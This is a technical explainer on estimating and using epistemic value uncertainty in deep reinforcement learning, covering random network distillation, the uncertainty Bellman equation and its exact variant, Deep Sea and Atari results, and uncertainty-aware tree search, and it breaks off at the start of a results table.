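# Epistemic uncertainty of value functions in deep reinforcement learning

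## What it means to be uncertain about long-term return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (such as the screen of a video game or the joint angles of a robot arm), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it picks actions. Above all, the agent needs to estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, because most problems have far too many states to list in a table. With limited data, the estimates can be badly wrong. An agent with some measure of how wrong they may be can explore where it is most uncertain, or avoid actions whose consequences its data do not show.

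The Q-function, or action value, makes "in the long run" exact. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1+\gamma\,r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots \mid s,a\big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The sum inside the brackets is the return. Because the return from now on equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in $s'$:

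$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into a training rule. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, gradient descent moves a network $Q_\theta$, the critic, towards a target $y$ by reducing the squared gap between them:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a'),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=\big(y-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is a lagging copy of the network's weights, which the training step treats as constant. Q-learning, the variant that looks for the best policy, replaces $Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$ with the highest Q-value in $s'$. In both cases the target contains the critic's own estimate, so an error at $s'$ spreads to $s$ and then to the states before it. The critic also outputs a value for every state and action, even those without data. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Space-Sampled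 Value Decay* that this value may be arbitrary, either too high or too low, in states the agent has never visited.

### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which remains however much data is collected. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the tosses accumulate, the belief about the probability of heads narrows around one half, while the distribution of single outcomes stays split between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.22 after one head and one tail and 0.05 after fifty of each, while the standard deviation of the next toss is 0.5 in both cases.

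The same split applies to returns. Let $Z$ be the random return, $\mathcal{D}$ the agent's data and $M$ an environment drawn from those that the data leave plausible. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid M)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_M\big(Q^\pi_M\big)$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the spread of returns due to chance within each plausible environment, averaged over those environments. The right-hand term is value uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty about the Q-function. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a small example in which the agent does not know one transition probability. Each candidate probability implies a distribution of returns with its own mean, so uncertainty about the probability gives a distribution over means.

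Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the randomness of returns rather than the agent's uncertainty about their mean. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to output the whole distribution of $Z$ instead of its mean. With enough data, the spread of that output settles at the true spread of returns instead of shrinking as the agent learns. Osband and colleagues (2018) show why this matters with an agent that already knows both reward distributions exactly. One action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the other always gives $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. An agent that acts on a random draw from its beliefs about the two means always takes the certain reward. An agent that draws from the two return distributions instead sees a 1 for the gamble half the time, and gambles.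 With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it loses an average of 0.2 in reward per decision, and this loss never shrinks. Adding a bonus for the spread of returns does not help either. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, observe that such an agent would keep choosing whichever action has the noisiest return.

Epistemic uncertainty and randomness in returns are hard to separate in practice. Early in training, the spread of a learned return distribution reflects the network's limited experience as well as randomness. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) builds an exploration bonus from the distribution's upper quantiles. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the mixing as a defect, because epistemic error on unfamiliar inputs adds to an estimate that should measure only randomness.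 The epistemic part of the spread, which exploration needs, shrinks as training continues.

### Novelty, and what lies behind the door

A cheaper idea is to ask only how unfamiliar the present state and action are. In a small problem the agent can count its visits $N(s,a)$ and use $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ as a measure of novelty. With camera images or game screens almost every state occurs once, and counting breaks down. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, replaces the count with a prediction error. It needs two networks. One, $f$, has random weights that never change. The other, $\hat f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on the observations $x$ that the agent collects, and the remaining error is the novelty signal:

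$$b(x)=\big\lVert \hat f_\theta(x)-f(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The error is small in states the agent has visited often, because the predictor has had many chances to fit them. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits, training the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The error on unseen images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew. In principle, a predictor could learn to match $f$ everywhere, which would erase the signal, but ordinary gradient training did not generalise that far in this test.

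An agent that seeks out errors in predicting the next observation will keep watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. Using a fixed random network also addresses this well-known problem. The output of $f$ contains no such randomness, so repeated visits to a state can reduce the error. RND thus measures a form of epistemic uncertainty, but only about the present observation, which is why researchers often call it myopic or local.

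How far this can be from value uncertainty shows in a small example. An agent has walked a corridor of three steps hundreds of times. It knows all the rewards along the way, and nothing there happens at random. At the end is a door that it has never opened, and its belief about the value of opening it has standard deviation 1. With a discount of 0.9, the value at the entrance of walking to the door and opening it is

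$$Q(\text{entrance})=r_1+0.9\,r_2+0.9^2\,r_3+0.9^3\,Q(\text{door})$$

The three rewards are constants, so only the last term is uncertain, and its standard deviation is $0.9^3\times 1=0.729$. The RND error at the entrance is close to zero. Both numbers are correct, because the RND error reflects how familiar the entrance is, even though what it leads to is unfamiliar.

Uncertainty does not travel back down the corridor merely because a critic learns by TD. An early paper on the problem, *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), notes that a network's uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks as it would in ordinary supervised learning, unless something also passes back the uncertainty about later states. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a version of this for a single step without reward or discount. Let the belief about the next state's value be $Y$, with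 mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and train an independent belief $X$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, to match it under squared error. The expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big]=(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2$$

and it is smallest at $\sigma=0$. Training ends in complete confidence about the earlier state, although its value is exactly as uncertain as that of the state after it.

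Visit counts can rank actions in the wrong order. Zanger's dissertation, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a submersible looking for new treasure with a logbook of 151 earlier dives. Fifty of them began by going left, where there is hardly anything left to discover. The other 101 began by going right, where a large stretch of sea beyond their tracks is still unexplored. A rule that favours the less-tried first move would go left, even though there is more left to explore on the right.

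### Deep Sea

The submersible belongs to a family of tests that goes back to *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's Deep Sea problem, the agent starts in the top left cell of an $N\times N$ grid and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right varies from cell to cell. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, and the agent can open it only by moving right at every step. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy earns 0.99 per episode.

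An agent that presses buttons at random makes all $N$ correct choices with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a million for $N=20$ and one in $10^{15}$ for $N=50$. An agent that goes right wherever it knows how and guesses elsewhere needs only $(N+1)/2$ episodes on average.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues use the grid to compare ways of exploring. An agent that usually takes the action it estimates to be best, with occasional random moves, needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn, because the small penalty for moving right steers it away from the chest. An agent that explores only for immediate information may never learn. Once it has found out what the two buttons do in the first cell, it gains no new information by moving right from that cell and still incurs the penalty. An optimistic agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds otherwise learns within $N$ episodes.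 An agent that draws one of the two possibilities at random before each episode learns within $2N$ episodes in expectation. The researchers use "deep exploration" to mean exploration that considers what an action will make it possible to learn later.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made Deep Sea a standard benchmark, with grid sizes from 10 to 50 and 10,000 episodes per run, and it was still in use in 2026. Deep Sea tests a single ability, and its grids are small enough for values to be stored in a table. A good score is therefore little evidence of whether an uncertainty estimate stays reliable when a network must generalise across images or noisy dynamics.

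### Acting on value uncertainty

Write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for the mean of the agent's belief about an action value and $\sigma_Q(s,a)$ for its standard deviation. There are four common ways to use them. Thompson sampling draws one plausible Q-function from the belief and acts as if it were true:

$$\tilde Q\sim p(Q\mid\mathcal{D}),\qquad a=\arg\max_{a}\tilde Q(s,a)$$

For deep exploration, the agent has to follow the same sampled value function for a whole episode. If it sampled a new one at every step, it would start toward a distant reward and change direction halfway.

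Optimism adds a multiple of the uncertainty, with a coefficient $\beta\geq 0$ that somebody has to choose:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\big[\hat Q(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_Q(s,a)\big]$$

The rule comes from bandit problems, where each decision stands alone and the bonus can be a simple function of the visit count $N(a)$. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the best-known form of this bonus, $\sqrt{2\log t/N(a)}$ after $t$ decisions. In sequential problems, the argument for using $\sigma_Q$ is that the optimal Q-function determines the best action, so uncertainty about that function bears directly on which action to choose. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) start from this argument in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* and add that existing deep approximations have been brittle.

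Pessimism changes the sign:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\big[\hat Q(s,a)-\beta\,\sigma_Q(s,a)\big]$$

Pessimism about uncertain values suits an agent that learns from fixed data and cannot test new actions, because a critic's errors on those actions would otherwise mislead it. Zanger's example is a submersible travelling through kraken-filled waters with only other divers' logbooks as a guide. Its safest route combines stretches that other divers have already survived.

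An agent may also decline a task $z$ altogether. It looks at the first state $s_0$ and attempts the task only if

$$\sigma_Q(s_0,a_0,z)\leq c,\qquad a_0=\arg\max_{a}\hat Q(s_0,a,z)$$

for some threshold $c$. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, test a version with a quota in place of the threshold: the agent rejects a fixed number of tasks, those with the highest uncertainty at the start, and then has to attempt one of the rest.

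These rules can lead to different choices in the corridor. Suppose the rewards along it are zero, the door has a mean value of 0.4, and a familiar alternative at the entrance is worth exactly 0.5. Going for the door then has a mean value of $0.729\times 0.4\approx 0.29$, with a standard deviation of 0.73. With $\beta=1$, the optimist values going for the door at 1.02 and sets off, while the pessimist values it at $-0.44$ and stays. If the belief is normal, Thompson sampling sends the agent to the door in about 39% of episodes. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse an assignment to open the door. If the optimist used the near-zero novelty of the entrance instead of 0.73, it would stay at the entrance in every episode.

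### What a novelty bonus already does

That last comparison is unfair to novelty methods as people use them. Few of them compare novelty between the actions at hand. They add a bonus $b$ to the reward, and TD learning then does the rest. The critic learns the old Q-function plus

$$B^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[b(s,a)+\gamma\,b(s',a')+\gamma^2\,b(s'',a'')+\cdots \mid s,a\big]$$

which obeys a Bellman equation of its own. If $b$ is 1 at the door and zero everywhere else, $B^\pi$ at the entrance is 0.73, the very number that value uncertainty gave.

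RND agents plan for the sum of future RND errors, so they can seek distant novelty even if the error itself is myopic. Burda and colleagues gave their agents a separate value output for novelty, trained on returns that continue past the end of a game, reasoning that novel states in the next game count too. They tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without access to the game's score, agents that discounted novelty by 0.999 per step explored more rooms than agents that discounted it by 0.99, and one run reached 21 rooms. With the score included, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

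A bonus passed back in this way can still differ in size from the value uncertainty. Per-step bonuses add up differently from per-step variances, and *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) gives an example in which the bonus exceeds the true uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. A bonus can also be large where the value is hardly in doubt, since a screen may look new although the right action is obvious. In the 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues give an example in which the reward depends linearly on $d$ unknown numbers. Visiting every region of the $d$-dimensional space to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ measurements, whereas an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the reward needs on the order of $d$. They also tested a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ on Deep Sea with exact visit counts. It did not match their own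 method, an ensemble of value functions, at any value of $\beta$. The exact counts favored the bonus, but the comparison covers only one kind of grid and was run by the developers of the winning method. How often the size of the bonus matters in larger tasks is an open question.

Novelty bonuses and value uncertainty may also differ in how they treat actions that the agent has never tried. A reward bonus reaches the critic only through recorded transitions, and an untried action has none, so its value is whatever the network happens to output. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by adding a count-based bonus when the agent chooses an action as well as in the targets. The novelty measure may also need correcting. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that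 a learned bonus tends towards zero on states very unlike the training data, and corrects this with a frozen random network. Whether a method is optimistic before a first visit therefore depends on its details and can't be determined from the label "novelty" or "value uncertainty" alone.

Uncertainty about long-term return depends on the policy being followed. The novelty output of an RND agent estimates what that agent's current, exploring policy will encounter, but someone deciding whether to deploy a different policy needs the uncertainty along the path that policy will take. In the corridor, a policy that turns back before the door has no value uncertainty at the entrance, while one that opens the door a tenth of the time and otherwise takes a known reward has a standard deviation of 0.07. In principle, a designer can learn $B^\pi$ afresh for each policy by TD learning on old data. Experiments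 are needed to determine how much computation this takes and how reliable the estimate is where the policy goes outside the data.

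## The uncertainty Bellman equation: passing variance back through time

Zanger and colleagues point out that one-step novelty measures such as RND don't yield value uncertainty without a way to pass uncertainty back to earlier states. The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) provides one. Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, where they derived a recursion for the variance of Q-values with the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation. An agent can therefore learn the variance by TD, much as it learns the Q-function.

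### Deriving the bound

The derivation concerns an agent in an environment with finitely many states and episodes of $H$ steps. The agent's data leave it with a belief (a Bayesian posterior) about the mean reward $\mu(s,a)$ of each action and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state. Drawing rewards $\tilde\mu$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$ from this belief gives one plausible environment. The Q-function of a policy $\pi$ in that environment follows by working backwards from the end of the episode, where $\tilde Q_{H+1}=0$:

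$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\tilde\mu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde Q_{h+1}(s',a')$$

Different draws give different Q-functions, and their variance at $(s,a)$ is the value uncertainty. Computing this variance exactly is intractable except in very small problems, so O'Donoghue and colleagues look for an upper bound.

The derivation assumes that the agent never visits the same state twice within an episode, that mean rewards lie in a known interval from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, and that the policy is fixed. The limit on rewards means that no Q-value can exceed $Q_{\max}=HR_{\max}$ in magnitude. One can satisfy the first assumption by treating the same place at step 3 and at step 7 as two different states. This assumption makes errors in the agent's belief about what happens at $s$ independent of its errors about later values, provided that its beliefs about different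 states are also independent of each other. Later papers on the equation state that condition as a separate assumption.

Independence lets the variance split into a part from the reward and a part from what follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde\mu(s,a)+\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'}\pi\,\tilde P\,\tilde Q_{h+1}\Big)$$

Let $\bar P$ be the mean of the belief about the transition probabilities. The sum in the brackets is a weighted average of the quantities $\tilde P\tilde Q_{h+1}/\bar P$, with weights $\pi\bar P$ that add up to 1. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), so

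$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'}\pi\,\tilde P\,\tilde Q_{h+1}\Big)\leq\sum_{s',a'}\pi\,\bar P\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde P\,\tilde Q_{h+1})}{\bar P^2}$$

Because $\tilde P$ and $\tilde Q_{h+1}$ are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde P\,\tilde Q_{h+1})=\mathrm{Var}(\tilde P)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde Q_{h+1}^2\big]+\bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Q_{h+1})\leq Q_{\max}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde P)+\bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde Q_{h+1})$$

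Putting these together gives what the paper calls a Bellman inequality:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde Q_h(s,a)\leq\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi\,\bar P\,\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde Q_{h+1}(s',a'),\qquad \nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde\mu(s,a)+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)}{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

The local uncertainty $\nu$ depends only on what the agent knows about one state and action. It is a measure of one-step novelty, and under standard priors it is at most a constant divided by the visit count. The UBE replaces the inequality with an equality and calls the solution $u$:

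$$u_h(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi\,\bar P\,u_{h+1}(s',a'),\qquad u_{H+1}=0$$

The proof that $u$ is never smaller than the true variance works backwards by induction. After the last step, both are zero. Suppose $u_{h+1}$ is at least as large as the variance for every state and action at step $h+1$. The weights $\pi\bar P$ are never negative, so replacing the variance with $u_{h+1}$ cannot lower the right-hand side of the Bellman inequality. The result is $u_h$, which is therefore at least as large as the variance at step $h$.

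If the agent discounts future rewards by $\gamma$, the recursion discounts future variance by $\gamma^2$, because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. In the corridor from the previous section, a variance of 1 at the door becomes $0.81^3\approx0.53$ at the entrance, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.73 found there. *Mind Dreamer* (2026), which concerns learned world models, still uses the squared discount.

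The bound can be very loose. Suppose an action has two possible next states, both with a value of exactly 5, in a problem where $Q_{\max}$ is 10. Because the values are equal, uncertainty about the transition adds nothing to the value uncertainty. Yet if the agent believes the two states are equally likely, with confidence equivalent to 25 observations, the transition part of $\nu$ is 3.8, a standard deviation of nearly 2. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, remark that the constant from the proof is too large in most cases and that practical versions use a hand-picked one. A hand-picked constant makes the estimate more useful, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

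### Why variances and not standard deviations

The previous section mentioned an example in which novelty bonuses exceed the true uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt H$. In that example, an agent chooses between two actions at the start. One ends the episode with a single random reward of variance $\sigma^2$. The other leads down a chain of $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. The agent knows where every action leads and only has to learn the mean rewards.

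Suppose the agent has tried each action $n=25$ times, with $H=10$ and $\sigma=1$. For the single reward, the variance of its belief about the mean is $1/25=0.04$, a standard deviation of 0.2. For the chain, the variance at each state is $0.1/25=0.004$. Ten of these add up to 0.04, so the chain's value also has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is what the UBE gives. A conventional bonus is proportional to the standard deviation at each state, here 0.063. When TD learning adds ten of these, the chain gets a bonus of 0.63. To bring that down to 0.2, the agent would have to go down the chain 250 times.

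O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this problem with a mean of 1 for the single reward and 0 for the chain, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The agent that used the UBE quickly settled on the better action. The agent with summed bonuses took much longer, even though the researchers had tuned the size of its bonus.

The result assumes that the errors along the chain are independent. If they were perfectly positively correlated, their standard deviations would add, the true uncertainty would be 0.63, and the UBE would underestimate it by a factor of three. A neural network that uses the same weights for neighbouring states may well make such errors. Without independence, $u$ can be too small as well as too large.

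### The deep version and its Atari test

With a table of states, the local uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/n$. A network needs a substitute for the count $n$. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the outputs of its last hidden layer, a vector of features $\phi(s)$, because the Q-values are a linear function of them. The local uncertainty is then the variance of a prediction in ordinary linear regression:

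$$\hat\nu(s,a)=\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\,\phi(s),\qquad \Sigma_a=(\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a)^{-1}$$

The rows of $\Phi_a$ are the feature vectors of all states in which the agent has taken action $a$. A state thus counts as familiar if its features resemble those of states where the agent has already tried the action. The agent need not invert a matrix at every step, because each new feature vector $\phi$ updates $\Sigma_a$ directly:

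$$\Sigma_a\leftarrow\Sigma_a-\frac{\Sigma_a\phi\phi^\top\Sigma_a}{1+\phi^\top\Sigma_a\phi}$$

With a single feature that always equals 1 and a starting value of 1, repeated visits give $1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on, as an inverse visit count would.

Features that help predict the return should pick up small but important details, such as the ball in the game *Breakout*, and ignore irrelevant changes in the background. Novelty in these features is therefore more relevant to the task than novelty in the raw image. However, the formula treats the features as known, although they change throughout training, and $\Sigma_a$ keeps contributions from old features that the network no longer produces.

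A second output of the network learns the variance $u$ by TD, with the target

$$y_u=\phi(s)^\top\Sigma_a\,\phi(s)+\gamma^2u(s',a')$$

The variance output $u(s,a)$ has its own hidden layer of 512 units. Its gradients stop before they reach the shared layers, so learning the variance does not disturb the Q-values. At every step, the agent draws a new number $\zeta_a$ from a standard normal distribution for each action and takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\beta\,\zeta_a\sqrt{u(s,a)}$.

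Little of the proof carries over to this agent, because states can recur within a game, the policy changes as the agent learns, the local uncertainty is a rough estimate, and the network solves the recursion only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues list every assumption except the limit on rewards as broken, and they describe the method as a heuristic.

They tested it on 57 Atari games, training on 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. The starting point was DQN, an established deep Q-learning agent that explores with occasional random moves. One comparison agent kept those random moves and had a novelty bonus, the square root of the same $\hat\nu$, added to its reward. Of the two UBE versions, the one-step version used the target above, while the $n$-step version added up local uncertainties over 150 steps before relying on the network's own estimate, so uncertainty about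 an unfamiliar state reached the estimates for earlier states faster. The table gives scores as percentages of a human expert's.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean without *Atlantis* | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 189 | 21 |
| DQN with novelty bonus | 77 | 473 | 225 | 24 |
| UBE, one-step | 95 | 776 | 279 | 26 |
| UBE, $n$-step | 126 | 440 | 325 | 35 |

The $n$-step version has the best median but a lower mean than plain DQN. The lower mean is due to one game, *Atlantis*, where DQN scored 28,663% and the $n$-step version 6,890%. Without *Atlantis*, ranking the methods by mean gives the same order as ranking them by the number of games above human level.

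The results favour the full method over DQN, but they don't isolate the effect of passing back variances. The $n$-step version also passed uncertainty back faster than the bonus agent could, because every agent used one-step Q-learning. The one-step version is a fairer match for the bonus agent, and its median was 95 against the bonus agent's 77. But these two agents differed in more than the recursion, since the one-step version explored by Thompson sampling and the bonus agent by random moves.

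On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the one-step version consistently scored about 500 points, the reward for finding the first key and entering the second room. With a larger $\beta$ and 500 million frames, the $n$-step version scored about 3,000. RND agents later got much further into the game.

Imagawa and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They used the RND error as the local uncertainty and passed it back as a variance in PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. They compared this with ordinary RND, which also uses PPO but treats the error as a reward. In a small grid with two randomly rewarding tiles, the variance version learned more efficiently over ten seeds, and it did better still when exact visit counts replaced RND. On six Atari games the difference was small, and the main gain was faster learning on *Frostbite*. The same novelty signal can therefore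 be more useful as a variance than as a reward, though the advantage was large only in the grid.

### From a bound to an exact equation

The looseness of the bound also affects exploration. In experiments on small problems, Markou and Rasmussen (2019) found that it increased regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy. Luis, Bottero and colleagues cite this in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) as a reason to look for an exact equation.

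Zhou, Li and Wang had already tightened the bound in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (2019). Let $V_M(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in a plausible environment $M$, averaged over the policy's actions, and let $\bar V(s)$ be its mean over all plausible environments. Their local uncertainty uses these mean values instead of the worst case $Q_{\max}$:

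$$w(s)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_M}[\bar V(s')]\big)$$

For the two next states that are both worth 5, $w$ is zero, as it should be.

The new bound still overestimates the variance when the environment is random. Suppose a coin toss decides between two next states, and the agent knows the coin is fair. The agent's beliefs about the two states' values are independent, each with mean 5 and variance 1. Ignoring the discount, the value before the toss is the average of the two values. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so its variance is 0.5. The recursion instead averages the two variances and gets 1.

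Luis and colleagues remove this error. If the rewards are known, only the average value of the next state can vary between plausible environments:

$$\mathrm{Var}_M\big(V_M(s)\big)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}_M\big[(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_M}V_M(s'))^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar P}\,\bar V(s')\big)^2\Big)$$

Both squares have the form $(\mathbb{E}[Y])^2$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Substituting this and using independence, without any inequality, gives an equation for the variance $U$ itself:

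$$U(s)=\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar P}\big[U(s')\big],\qquad u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\bar P}\big(\bar V(s')\big)-\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P_M}\big(V_M(s')\big)\big]$$

Here the new local term $u$ is the variance of the mean values across the possible next states, minus the average variance due to chance within each plausible environment. For the coin, the mean values are equal, so their variance is zero. Within a plausible environment the two values usually differ, and the average variance is 0.5. The local term is then $-0.5$, and adding the next states' variance of 1 gives the correct 0.5.

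A negative local uncertainty corrects for errors that cancel. Luis and colleagues give an example with four plausible environments in which the true variance is 15.7 and the bound is 21.3, which is 36% too high as a variance and about 16% too high as a standard deviation. The bound equals the true variance when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, or when the agent is certain about the values that come next.

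To use the equation, the agent samples environments from its belief, solves each for its values and calculates $u$ from the results. The variance of those sampled values is already an estimate of $U$, which raises the question of why the equation is needed. Luis and colleagues tested this simpler estimate, along with the 2019 bound and an agent that samples one plausible environment per episode and acts on it.

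On Deep Sea, with 1,000 episodes and five seeds, the exact equation gave the lowest regret at every grid size. It also did best over ten seeds in a grid of seven rooms, where each action has a 5% chance of landing the agent in a random neighbouring cell. In that grid, the plain variance of the sampled values was larger than the estimates from either equation, and the agent using it explored for longer than necessary. The assumptions guarantee that the 2019 bound is at least as large as the variance it bounds, but the one about revisiting states fails here because the agent can walk in circles through the rooms. The exact equation's better result there may therefore be partly due to a smaller exploration bonus rather than a more accurate one.

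Gains were modest in neural-network experiments on simulated robots. In a pendulum task with rare rewards, the exact equation beat the 2019 bound at all three noise levels, but an agent with no optimism also performed well.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, then found that when they applied the theory to neural networks, the local term was so small that a network had trouble learning anything from it. The term was often around 0.001, even when the critics disagreed strongly. It depends on how much the average value differs between the next states that the learned models predict, so it can be close to zero if the average value is flat or the models agree.

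Their algorithm, QU-SAC, instead uses the variance between critics at $(s,a)$ as the local term. That variance already estimates the uncertainty about the whole future, and the recursion adds it up again at every later step. If the critics' variance were the same along a path, a discount of 0.99 would multiply it by about 49, and the standard deviation by about seven. The result is still an upper bound in theory, but a much looser one than the bound the exact equation was meant to replace.

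The sign of a single coefficient determines whether QU-SAC is optimistic or pessimistic. Over five seeds, QU-SAC did best on four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for each movement. In the pendulum task, agents that ignored uncertainty never found the reward, while agents that directly used the critics' variance found it only with some seeds.

The experiments on learning from fixed data used 12 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, covering three simulated robots. QU-SAC's average normalised score was 70.2, against 66.8 to 68.7 for three comparable methods and 79.3 for CBOP, the best at the time. This version of QU-SAC also takes the lower of two critics' estimates as a precaution. Without that precaution it averaged 70.4, so the uncertainty penalty was enough by itself. The experiments are better evidence for passing critic disagreement back through time than for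 exact variances.

### Uncertainty inside a planner

The methods so far learn a single number for the uncertainty of an action and use it directly. An agent that plans ahead can also examine the possible futures that this number summarizes. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero do this for values, using Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, they simulate many paths into the future and evaluate the end of each with a learned value function. AlphaZero simulates with the true rules of the environment, while MuZero uses a learned model of them.

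Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, carry uncertainty through the same search. A simulated path of $T$ steps has a return $G$ with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r_j)+\gamma^{2T}u(s_T)$$

Here $\tilde r_j$ is the uncertain reward prediction at step $j$, and $u(s_T)$ comes from a UBE output for the state where the path ends. For each action, the planner averages the standard deviations of all paths that begin with it. All paths rely on the same networks, so their errors may not cancel, but this average is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the action's estimated value however strongly the errors are correlated. The planner adds a multiple of this bound to the estimated value when deciding which path to simulate next.

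Within a single path, the formula still assumes independent errors. Oren and colleagues note that summing standard deviations would not underestimate the uncertainty even without this assumption, but this is the same sum that was $\sqrt H$ too large in the chain. They also don't trust the UBE output in unfamiliar states. To guard against errors in the learned value uncertainty, their Deep Sea agents never let the uncertainty at the end of a path fall below the one-step local novelty there divided by $1-\gamma^2$.

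One test was to write programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. A program is a sequence of up to ten numbers from 0 to 15, which allows about a trillion possibilities, and the agent receives a reward only when its program passes every test case. In the harder of two tasks, returning the input unchanged, the shortest known solution has six numbers. Over 15 seeds, the uncertainty-aware planner found correct programs with far fewer samples than AlphaZero. It did best when its visit counts ignored the program text and recorded only what the program did to its input and output. But the AlphaZero baseline had no novelty signal, so this test can't separate the benefit of the search from that of counting.

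The Deep Sea experiments included the missing comparison, a second set of agents that used the same kind of value uncertainty when choosing a real move but not in the search. The table shows the average number of steps before an agent first reached the goal on a $40\times40$ grid, and the share of seeds that reached it.

| Planner and novelty measure | Uncertainty in the search | Uncertainty only when acting |
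|---|---|---|
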